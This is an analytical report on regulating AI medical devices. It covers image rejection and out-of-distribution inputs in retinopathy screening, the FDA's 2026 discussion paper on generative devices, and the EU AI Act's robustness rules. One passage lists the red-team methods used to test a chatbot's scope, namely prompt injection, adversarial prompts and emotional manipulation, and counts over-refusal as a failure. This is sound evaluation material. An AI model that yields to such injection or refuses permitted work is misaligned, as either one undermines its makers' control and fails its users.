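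Sensitivity falls below the 85% target if every rejected patient goes home. It rises slightly if they all see an eye doctor, but 23 of those referrals are unnecessary. The effect is small in both cases because the device rejected so few people in the trial. It would have been much larger in Karlsburg, where IDx-DR found moderate or severe retinopathy in 152 patients and gave no result for 320. Referring both groups would send 54% of patients to an eye doctor. Karlsburg's patients were sicker than the trial's, and some had already been treated for retinopathy. The American authorisation excludes such patients.

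The device may also reject images from some racial groups more often than others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the 819 people they could fully analyse and the 73 they could not. However, Black participants made up 28% of the 819 and 47% of the 73, and a simple comparison of these shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. The 73 include the 40 people without a reference grade, so the published table does not show how many Black participants the device itself rejected.

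### What the special controls require

IDx-DR came to market through the De Novo route, so the FDA created a new device type for it, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and set binding special controls for that type. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, covers input image quality in some detail.

The manufacturer must document how the camera hardware affects performance, set minimum specifications for it, and plan for operator failures. Clinical tests must take place under the anticipated conditions of use and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. The manufacturer must also provide a training programme on taking good images and test whether it works. It must warn on the label about factors that harm image quality and tell clinics there not to screen for diseases outside the indications for use.

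IDx met the requirement on variability with a small study in which three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two Topcon NW400 cameras. Twenty-three of the 24 people got the same result every time. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for use with the NW400. Under this restriction approach, the manufacturer did not have to show that the software works with other cameras, because the label excludes them.

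The controls set no limit on the share of patients a device may reject, though IDx's own validation plan aimed for usable photographs from at least 80% of people who completed the procedure. The controls also do not require an automatic quality check, a test on OOD images or a plan for monitoring after release. The FDA's list of risks for this device type includes operators submitting poor photographs, but it does not separately list good photographs of unfamiliar eyes, which would have to come under the general risk of false results. The FDA relies mainly on clinical testing, software validation and labelling to address that risk.

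### Rejection in Thai clinics

Rejecting images has drawbacks that accuracy figures do not measure. Google's researchers spent eight months visiting 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses were using the company's retinopathy system. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. The software could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

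The device rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes blurs and dark areas that might hide the anatomy needed for a firm answer. This difference between the clinic images and the training scans is covariate shift, and the system was right to be cautious about such images.

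When the device rejected an image, nurses had to send the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them. Slow internet connections added to the delays, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) attribute the trouble to a mismatch between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with few resources can produce.

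Google then changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This spared patients some needless trips but used the specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

### Sharp photographs of unfamiliar eyes

A quality check can catch some inputs that don't show the retina. At Temple, some of the unusable photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. A curtain is semantically novel, and a detector that checks for enough visible retina should reject it. But a sharp, well-lit photograph of a retina with an unfamiliar disease can meet every criterion in IDx-DR's quality check.

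The pivotal trial provides a little evidence on such cases. Among the 819 people with results, the expert readers saw an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 and signs associated with macular degeneration, another retinal disease, in 26. IDx-DR reported more than mild retinopathy in 5 of the 11 and 13 of the 26, or about half, compared with 29% of all participants with results. It may have mistaken some signs of other diseases for retinopathy, though some of these people may have had retinopathy as well. The rest got a negative result. For an eye with glaucoma alone, that result is correct because the device checks only for more than mild retinopathy, but the patient could easily take it to mean that the eye is healthy.

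These cases can't show how often the quality check would reject photographs of an unfamiliar disease, because the count includes only people whose photographs passed it. The training images may also have included similar eyes, in which case these cases were not OOD.

The software can also wrongly detect disease in healthy eyes, even when the image is in focus. Abràmoff and colleagues found that specificity was higher in people over 65. They suggest that a shiny membrane on younger retinas can look like the fatty deposits of macular oedema.

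The check also cannot detect disease outside the photograph. In Karlsburg, IDx-DR graded 26 patients' retinopathy as milder than a full eye examination did. In 88.5% of these cases, an ophthalmologist who looked only at the photographs also gave a milder grade, so the missed damage was probably outside the image.

There is even less evidence on unfamiliar populations and cameras. Only 12 of the 819 people in the trial's main analysis were Asian, and about three of them would have had the target condition at the trial's overall disease rate. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) used photographs from several camera models in Thailand's national screening programme, but excluded patients who had any other retinal disease.

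A manufacturer could test this directly and fairly cheaply by submitting sharp photographs of rare retinal diseases, and others from unapproved cameras, and counting how many the device rejects. Neither the pivotal trial nor the Karlsburg study reports such a test. The trial also excluded people known to have a blocked retinal vein, but a primary care clinic could see this condition in a patient who has never had an eye examination.

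## Generative medical devices and requests outside their approved use

IDx-DR accepts four photographs per patient, all from one model of camera, while a medical chatbot accepts anything its users type. Such chatbots use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of results. The FDA is still deciding how to regulate these devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives the fullest account of its thinking.

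### Why the input distribution is unknown

To tell whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), one needs some idea of what the training data contained. MD Anderson can look through the scans used to train its liver model, but the maker of a medical chatbot often can't inspect the training data because it builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained.

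The FDA took this problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. FDA slides for the meeting said that open-ended inputs and outputs make the intended use hard to define, and that the foundation model comes from outside the manufacturer. MedTech Dive reported from the meeting that training datasets are so large that even the developers may not know everything about their models. Sonja Fulmer, an FDA official, said at the meeting that the agency had denied products because of inadequate representation. It is hard to see how a reviewer could judge this for training data that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA has seen.

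Users are also part of the problem. The FDA has traditionally relied on tests with a representative sample of inputs, but for generative devices it now thinks that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* points out that a new version of the model may respond differently, which changes what the user types next. Two versions of a chatbot could therefore receive different questions from the same patients.

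Many requests outside a chatbot's approved use will still resemble its model's training data. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for adults with high blood pressure, and a parent asks it about a toddler's fever. The foundation model was probably trained on thousands of texts about feverish toddlers, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag the question. The question is familiar but not permitted, like an open California freeway for a Waymo car. A robotaxi can check its position on a map, but the chatbot has to infer from wording such as "my little one" that the patient is not an adult.

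The model may also answer the parent quite well, which makes the limit harder to defend. The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, warns in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* that AI systems may show capabilities beyond their validated scope, and that this increases the risk of unintended use.

One solution is to use a language model for the conversation and a deterministic protocol for the decisions. According to Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, UpDoc's device works this way. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, but whether it counts as a generative device is debatable. The Congressional Research Service found no generative device that the FDA appeared to have authorised, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that none was on the market. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since UpDoc's protocol limits what an odd question can lead to.

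### What the FDA has put forward

The discussion paper imposes no requirements on manufacturers. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not convey what evidence the agency expects in future submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away and notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019.

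The FDA would judge the risk of each software function on two axes. The first runs from giving general information, through directing a user towards an action, to acting without supervision. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, listed in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, though both are only information. Directive advice still counts as directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

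Higher-risk functions would need more evidence, but Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them.

Evidence before sale would come from benchmarks, which are standardised tests outside the clinic, followed by confirmation under realistic clinical conditions. Both would test the finished device rather than the foundation model alone. This partly avoids the problem of hidden training data, since a tester can measure a device's behaviour without knowing what data its model was trained on. The FDA proposes ten benchmark elements, and the three most relevant here concern scope, calibration and robustness.

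### Staying within scope

For the element on scope, testers would try to push the device outside its intended use. Innolitics lists adversarial prompts, hidden instructions meant to override the maker's own (prompt injection), emotional manipulation, and conversations that drift out of scope over several turns. Refusing a request that the device should handle (over-refusal) also counts as a failure.

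Counting both wrongly answered and wrongly refused requests prevents a manufacturer from passing the scope test with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. Similarly, a strict image filter can make a diagnostic model look more accurate than it is. The two error rates correspond to a detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate, except that the chatbot must identify requests outside the approved use rather than inputs unlike the training data. Manufacturers would have to set their acceptance criteria before testing.

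Results for single messages can make a device look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot refuses an out-of-scope request 99% of the time, and a user tries 20 phrasings of it. If the attempts were independent, the probability of getting at least one answer would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, because the user can learn from each refusal and the chatbot may become more or less likely to refuse as the conversation goes on. Manufacturers should therefore report failures per conversation as well as per message.

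Refusing an out-of-scope request can be correct and still endanger the user. If someone tells a skin-care chatbot about crushing chest pain, it should tell them to call an ambulance, because a bare refusal could be fatal. The FDA covers emergency recognition in a separate element, which penalises a device for sending too many people to hospital as well as too few. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the risk grid to account for both harms.

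The manufacturer may not fully control what its device refuses. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third party's foundation model can shape refusal behaviour and content policies. An update from the model's developer could therefore make refusal rates differ from those the manufacturer measured before sale. The FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to such updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls.

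It also suggests a voluntary file in which the foundation model's developer would confidentially tell the FDA about training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for notifying customers of updates. This would help reviewers, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Calibration and deferral

A device is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Clinical deferral means handing a question to a clinician when the device is too unsure to answer it. The FDA groups calibration and clinical deferral in one element, under which it counts false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

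A chatbot can be well calibrated and still be unable to identify which questions it should defer to a clinician. For example, two chatbots might each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first reports 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 200 answers are wrong. The second reports 95% confidence on 800 questions, of which it gets 760 right, and 20% on the other 200, of which it gets 40 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but if it defers the 200 low-confidence questions, only 40 wrong answers reach users instead of 200. Clinicians would also receive 40 questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly. A calibration score alone would not distinguish these devices, so manufacturers should also report the share of questions deferred and the error rate on the rest.

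Outdated information is a case of concept shift. If a medical society lowers a recommended dose after the foundation model's training ends, a question about that dose will look ordinary. The device needs access to current guidelines, and testers need questions about recent guideline changes.

### Robustness

The robustness element covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. A paraphrase is a form of covariate shift, because the wording changes but the correct answer does not. Repeated runs are a newer concern because a generative model can give different answers to the same text, whereas IDx-DR's results hardly varied even when operators took new photographs. A separate element covers differences between groups of users, including dialect, accent and literacy.

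A chatbot that is consistently wrong can still pass these tests. The tests also provide little evidence about how it would handle a rare disease or a combination of drugs that no tester considered.

Public benchmarks can also suffer from what the FDA calls contamination, where the foundation model has seen the test questions during training. A contaminated test measures performance on familiar inputs, and a manufacturer that can't inspect the training data can't rule out contamination. Testers can avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold such datasets.

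Some clinical confirmation could use real questions through a shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care. This is a good way to learn what users ask before any answer can hurt them. It works less well for conversations, because users can't react to replies they never see. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when such evidence would be reliable enough.

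### Questions without a correct answer

A question can be within scope and still have no good answer. For example, a patient may ask how many days of antibiotics will cure the flu. Antibiotics do not work against the flu, so any number would be wrong, and the device should correct the premise. None of the ten elements that Innolitics lists specifically covers such questions, although the calibration element could include them.

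Ordinary medical exams do not test this ability, because every question has a correct option. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) systematically alters existing medical benchmarks, varying the number of plausible answer options and whether a correct answer is present. It reports that noise and ambiguity make language models less reliable in medicine.

It was sensible to vary the number of options separately from whether the correct answer was among them. Adding options makes any multiple-choice question harder, since a random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Removing the correct answer instead tests whether the model can detect that no option is correct. Two models with the same exam score could differ greatly in this ability.

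The experiment still differs from ordinary use, where a patient types a question into a chatbot without listing possible answers and may not realise that the premise is false. A manufacturer could test more realistically with pairs of questions, such as one about antibiotics for the flu, to see whether the device accepts a false premise, and one about antibiotics for strep throat, to see whether it rejects a sound one.

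### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Monitoring would then replace some of the evidence required before sale, whereas in the 2025 draft guidance it mainly supplements that evidence. WSGR describes three forms of monitoring. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could look for drift.

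Innolitics argues strongly for the trade, which its representative proposed at the 2024 committee meeting. The firm is paid by companies that would benefit, but its argument has merit because a premarket study tests one version of the model on one group of people, months before launch, and cannot reveal every failure that real users will trigger. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association made a related point in response to the FDA's 2025 request for comment, saying that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance.

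Rare failures are difficult to find under either approach. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A premarket test of 3,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of missing the problem. If the chatbot then handled 100,000 conversations a month, it would give dangerous advice about 120 times in a year. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations each month would have only a 45% chance of seeing at least one of those cases during that year.

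Reviewers would find dangerous advice much more often if they had a way to choose which conversations to read. If software picked out unusual conversations, and dangerous advice were 20 times as common among them, reviewers who read 500 of them a month would find at least one case in 63% of months. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might be useful for this even if it were too unreliable to block answers. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them.

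Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical of the trade because it would mean authorising devices while questions about their effectiveness remain, which the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do in practice. Innolitics also weakens its case by claiming that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence partly in exchange for monitoring that manufacturers already intend to do, though it might gain access to the results.

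The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements, including those after release, to rise gradually with risk. Responses to the 2025 request suggest that agreement may be hard to reach. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while industry groups opposed universal requirements for it, according to Healthcare Dive.

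This trade works only if the FDA can enforce the monitoring. Since 510(k) clearance generally doesn't require a monitoring plan, the agency would need to attach a binding condition, such as a special control, and be willing to withdraw devices that perform badly. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thinks the FDA already has enough power, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its routes to market, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*.

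Waiting until after release to look for failures is reasonable when the harms are too rare for any affordable study to find. It is much harder to justify for scope violations and false premises, because testers can write thousands of questions to check for these before launch without putting a patient at risk.

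## The EU AI Act's robustness rules for medical devices

The European Union has written robustness requirements into binding law, whereas the FDA mostly issues recommendations. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most medical devices with AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed these duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is the binding law on how a device's software must perform.

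### Which devices are high-risk

To count as high-risk, an AI system must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess it. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the member states, applies this test to each risk class in its guidance MDCG 2025-6. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the conditions, while most class I devices do not (MDCG, 2025). Software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so a model that reads X-rays for doctors is high-risk. A hospital that builds a similar model and uses it only in-house generally needs no notified body, and its model is not high-risk, even though it could receive just as many unfamiliar X-rays.

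The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which matters for AI inside a larger device. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The definition excludes AI used solely for convenience or for non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health. A detector of OOD inputs would probably count as a safety component, because it exists to keep unreliable results away from patients. An image filter would still count if its maker presented it as quality control but its failure could hurt someone.

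### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 is the Act's main rule on robustness. Its first paragraph requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and makers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The article does not mention out-of-distribution inputs, unfamiliar data or changes in the input distribution.

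In Article 15, "inconsistency" describes an X-ray from a new scanner better than "error" or "fault", since the scanner works as its manufacturer intended. The duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle may be an even stronger basis for covering such inputs, because hospitals replace equipment during a device's life. Covariate shift therefore seems to fall within Article 15. Whether semantic novelty does is less certain, because the model then has no correct answer to give consistently.

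The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but are not binding, come closer to covering unfamiliar inputs. *Recital 75*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of errors, faults and inconsistencies. One possible solution it suggests is a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". An unfamiliar input could be an anomaly, but it can also lie within the boundaries, which resemble the limits of the approved use.

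Article 15 itself does not require backup or fail-safe plans. It states that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which can include such plans, so a maker could rely on a model that better tolerates unusual inputs instead of a detector that rejects them.

The article explicitly requires makers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs, such as X-rays that someone has deliberately altered. The Act has no explicit requirement to detect X-rays that are unfamiliar because they come from a new machine. The FDA's draft guidance has the same imbalance.

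Legal scholars have criticised the vagueness of these provisions. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it are underspecified, which gives makers little concrete direction. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in Article 15. The wording is general because EU product laws usually contain only essential requirements and leave technical details to harmonised standards (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). The same article also has to cover both recruitment software and X-ray models, and a list of specific input changes would soon be out of date. But this approach depends on harmonised standards, and the standard on robustness is not ready.

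Spain's AI supervision agency has tried to fill the gap with a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The agency recommends that a high-risk system be able to detect when it is operating outside the input domain set by its intended purpose, and to stop in a controlled way if it cannot ensure robustness. If the system alerts the people responsible and nobody responds within a safe time, it should shut down automatically.

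The guide also distinguishes the approved use from the training data. It says robustness includes staying accurate on inputs that are within the system's domain but missing from the training data, such as an unusual liver in an approved patient. AESIA therefore wants systems to detect inputs outside the approved use and mainly to tolerate unfamiliar inputs inside it. This division is reasonable when tolerance is achievable, but it helps little when the maker did not know that such an input existed.

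### A chest X-ray model meets a new scanner

Article 15 works together with several other duties. For example, suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, trained on images from three manufacturers' machines. A hospital then buys a machine from a fourth manufacturer, whose image processing makes the edges of the lungs look sharper, a change in the inputs called covariate shift.

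Article 9, on risk management, requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the model in its intended use. The company must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions allow any X-ray machine, using the new machine is part of the intended use. If they allow only the original three, using the new machine is foreseeable misuse, because hospitals often replace machines and staff do not always reread the instructions. The company must therefore consider the new machine even if it restricts the intended use to the original three.

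Article 9 also requires the company to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chooses beforehand. Suppose the company sets a threshold of 90% sensitivity and tests the model on 50 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new machine. The model detects 46 of them, or 92%, and passes. But with so few images, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. If the true sensitivity is 92%, the company would need more than 500 such X-rays to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 90%. If one chest X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the company would have to collect more than 50,000 X-rays to find that many. A notified body should therefore check the sample size as well as the threshold.

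**Data (Article 10).** Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take into account the setting in which the maker intends the system to be used, including its geographical, contextual and functional characteristics. For devices, MDCG says the data should sufficiently represent "measurement inputs" as well as patients, so that results generalise. It also wants makers to identify circumstances in which the model may underperform, including over time. A company that markets its model for all X-ray machines would struggle to justify data from only three manufacturers. But if a fourth manufacturer's machine came onto the market after training, no data could have represented it, and the other duties have to cover the case.

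Article 13 requires the company to give hospitals instructions that state what accuracy and robustness to expect and disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data. In this case, they should name the three manufacturers and warn that performance on other machines is unknown. The FDA's draft guidance recommends much the same but is not binding. In practice, the person who buys the scanner may never see the instructions for the software.

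**Human oversight (Article 14).** The company must design the model so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), and disregard its output. A radiologist who sees a false alarm on a healthy lung can overrule it. A missed collapsed lung is harder to catch, because the screen shows no alarm, just as it would for a healthy patient. The radiologist would have to find the collapse without help, and then suspect the scanner after several such cases.

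MDCG treats human oversight as a form of risk control and ranks risk control measures by priority. Manufacturers should first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures, including alarms if necessary, and finally provide safety information. This order is a stronger argument for a detector than anything in Article 15, because it places a reliable alarm for unfamiliar scanners, if the company could build one, above a sentence in the instructions.

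In this case, the alarm could be simple. X-ray files normally record the make and model of the machine, so ordinary software could compare them with a list and reject images from any machine not on it. This check would miss a software update that changed the images but not the recorded make and model. To catch such a change, the company would need a detector that analyses the image itself.

**Monitoring (Article 72).** After release, the company must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime. The hospital, as the deployer, must monitor the model in use and inform the company where relevant. This would catch the problem eventually, but probably not soon. If the hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a month and sensitivity falls from 92% to 80% on the new machine, the average number of missed cases rises from 0.8 to 2 a month. Even at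 the old sensitivity, two or more misses would occur in about 19% of months, so one such month would be weak evidence that sensitivity had fallen. The hospital would also have to find out which cases the model had missed.

If the company then retrains the model on images from the new machine, it may need a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the maker planned in advance and a notified body assessed at the start. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. MDCG expects the EU's guidance on such plans to draw on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

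If a medical chatbot uses another company's foundation model, the Act requires the chatbot's maker and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The FDA has suggested only a voluntary file for the same purpose. The European duty is stronger, but a small device maker may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

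### What device law already requires

Until August 2028, a regulator acting on the X-ray case would have to use the Medical Device Regulation. Annex I requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. They must also develop, verify and validate it according to the state of the art, and reduce the risks from a single fault.

These rules suit conventional software, where a failure usually has a fault behind it. The X-ray model has no such fault, and it is repeatable because it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image. The requirement to perform in line with the intended use is more helpful, because a model that the company approved for all X-ray machines does not meet it if the model misses collapsed lungs on one of them. The regulation also requires clinical evidence that represents the intended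 use, risk management throughout the device's life, and surveillance after release. Existing law can therefore cover many failures on OOD inputs, but it does not specifically require makers to look for them.

MDCG 2025-6 acknowledges that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. It describes how the AI Act adds to those regulations and encourages manufacturers to combine the documentation for both. The guidance is not binding and says little about robustness. Its chapter on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity contains a single question, which is about cybersecurity. Elsewhere, it includes system robustness among the risks to assess and calls for testing under various conditions, but it does not list the conditions or suggest a pass mark. It mentions "dataset drift" once, as something that representative data should help to manage.

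For class IIa and IIb devices, notified bodies examine the technical documentation of representative devices rather than of every product, and MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to high-risk AI. Before granting a certificate, a notified body might check the robustness tests for one of a company's X-ray models but not for another in the same category. The legal duty applies to both models, but possibly no one outside the company has reviewed the evidence for the second.

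### The missing robustness standard

A harmonised standard could specify which changes in the input a maker must test and when a system should reject an input. Following it would also give the maker a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work on a system from design to retirement, and iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* page describes it as not specific to any sector. A company could follow it and still choose a weak test for new scanners. The draft standard on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

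Work on a robustness standard has returned to an earlier stage. AESIA's December 2025 guide described prEN 18229-2, a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, as the expected foundation for assessing both. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025). The draft's stated scope was "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular fields. The committee has since split the two subjects, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project and lists no draft text.

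The European standard's requirements for OOD inputs are therefore still undecided, less than two years before the duties apply. An international draft on assessing robustness, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, may indicate what they will look like. It includes "OOD" in its list of abbreviations and defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations of the input. A stability test could cover sharper lung edges, but only if someone had specified them as a perturbation. Following an international standard also gives no presumption of conformity with EU law unless the EU adopts and cites it.

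### Dates and older devices

The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The amendment also set several earlier deadlines, which will determine how much of the Act applies to devices and who checks compliance.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission publishes guidelines on combining AI Act procedures with those of product law |
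| 2 August 2027 | Commission specifies which AI Act duties it will limit where product law protects people equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission publishes guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies for devices that assess AI under transitional powers must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to medical devices |

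Devices already on the market by August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. MDCG 2025-6 had interpreted this exemption as covering only the individual products already placed on the market, but according to the amendment's recitals, it covers the whole type and model. If the company sells its first copy of the X-ray model in July 2028, it can keep selling new copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. This might include devices sold to public hospitals, if those count as public authorities.

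The exemption could discourage makers from fixing problems with OOD inputs. If retraining the model on images from the new scanner counts as a significant design change, the improved model must meet every high-risk duty, while the old one remains exempt. The Commission could reduce this problem by clarifying that retraining to correct a known weakness is not normally a significant change if the intended use stays the same. The improved model would then also be outside Article 15, but patients would still be better off with it than with the old one.

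### Whether device law should take over

The AI Act may stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which is still pending. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the reform would make device law the primary framework for medical AI by moving the device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where vehicle law already is. Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the product law instead.

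The 2026 amendment made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. In return, the Commission may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equivalent or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. This power does not cover the monitoring duty in Article 72. The political deal behind the amendment was a partial compromise for devices, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

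The main argument for the reform is that the AI Act duplicates much of device law. Both require risk management, quality management, technical documentation and monitoring, and the Parliament and Council accept that the AI Act has been a heavier burden than expected. Under the reform, small manufacturers would follow one framework, and notified bodies would check one set of requirements. Device law could also be more specific, since rules written for medical imaging could require tests on images from new scanners, children or patients with implants, which a standard for every industry is unlikely to do.

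Opponents of moving devices to Section B can cite the EU's own documents. MDCG concedes that device law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks. The recitals of the 2026 amendment describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, and they list poor robustness and unpredictable model behaviour among the risks the Act covers. If devices moved before device law contained equivalent rules, makers would no longer have an explicit robustness duty, only the general requirement that software be reliable.

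The argument about duplication is weak for OOD inputs. The two laws' procedures overlap a great deal, but only the AI Act has a specific rule on robustness, though a vague one. The dispute could be settled by following the machinery amendment, which obliges the Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on robustness and monitoring, into machinery law by 2 August 2028. If the Commission had the same obligation for device law, with a firm date, device law would probably be the better place for these rules, because it could name the changes in patients and equipment that matter in medicine. Without such an obligation, the present arrangement is safer, despite the extra paperwork.

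## European approval rules for automated driving

The pending reform would give medical devices the arrangement that vehicles already have. EU vehicle law is listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to driverless cars. Their makers must instead obtain type approval under a separate Commission regulation, which is more specific than Article 15 about what an automated driving system must detect.

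### The AI Act's indirect effect on vehicles

Only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amendment discussed in the previous section. They are Article 6(1), which defines such systems, Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws.

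*Article 109* of the EU's AI Act adds a paragraph to the 2019 vehicle safety regulation. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting detailed rules on AI safety components in automated vehicles. This duty is weak because the Commission could consider the robustness requirement in Article 15, decide that vehicle law already covers the matter, and add nothing. Article 109 places no duty on manufacturers.

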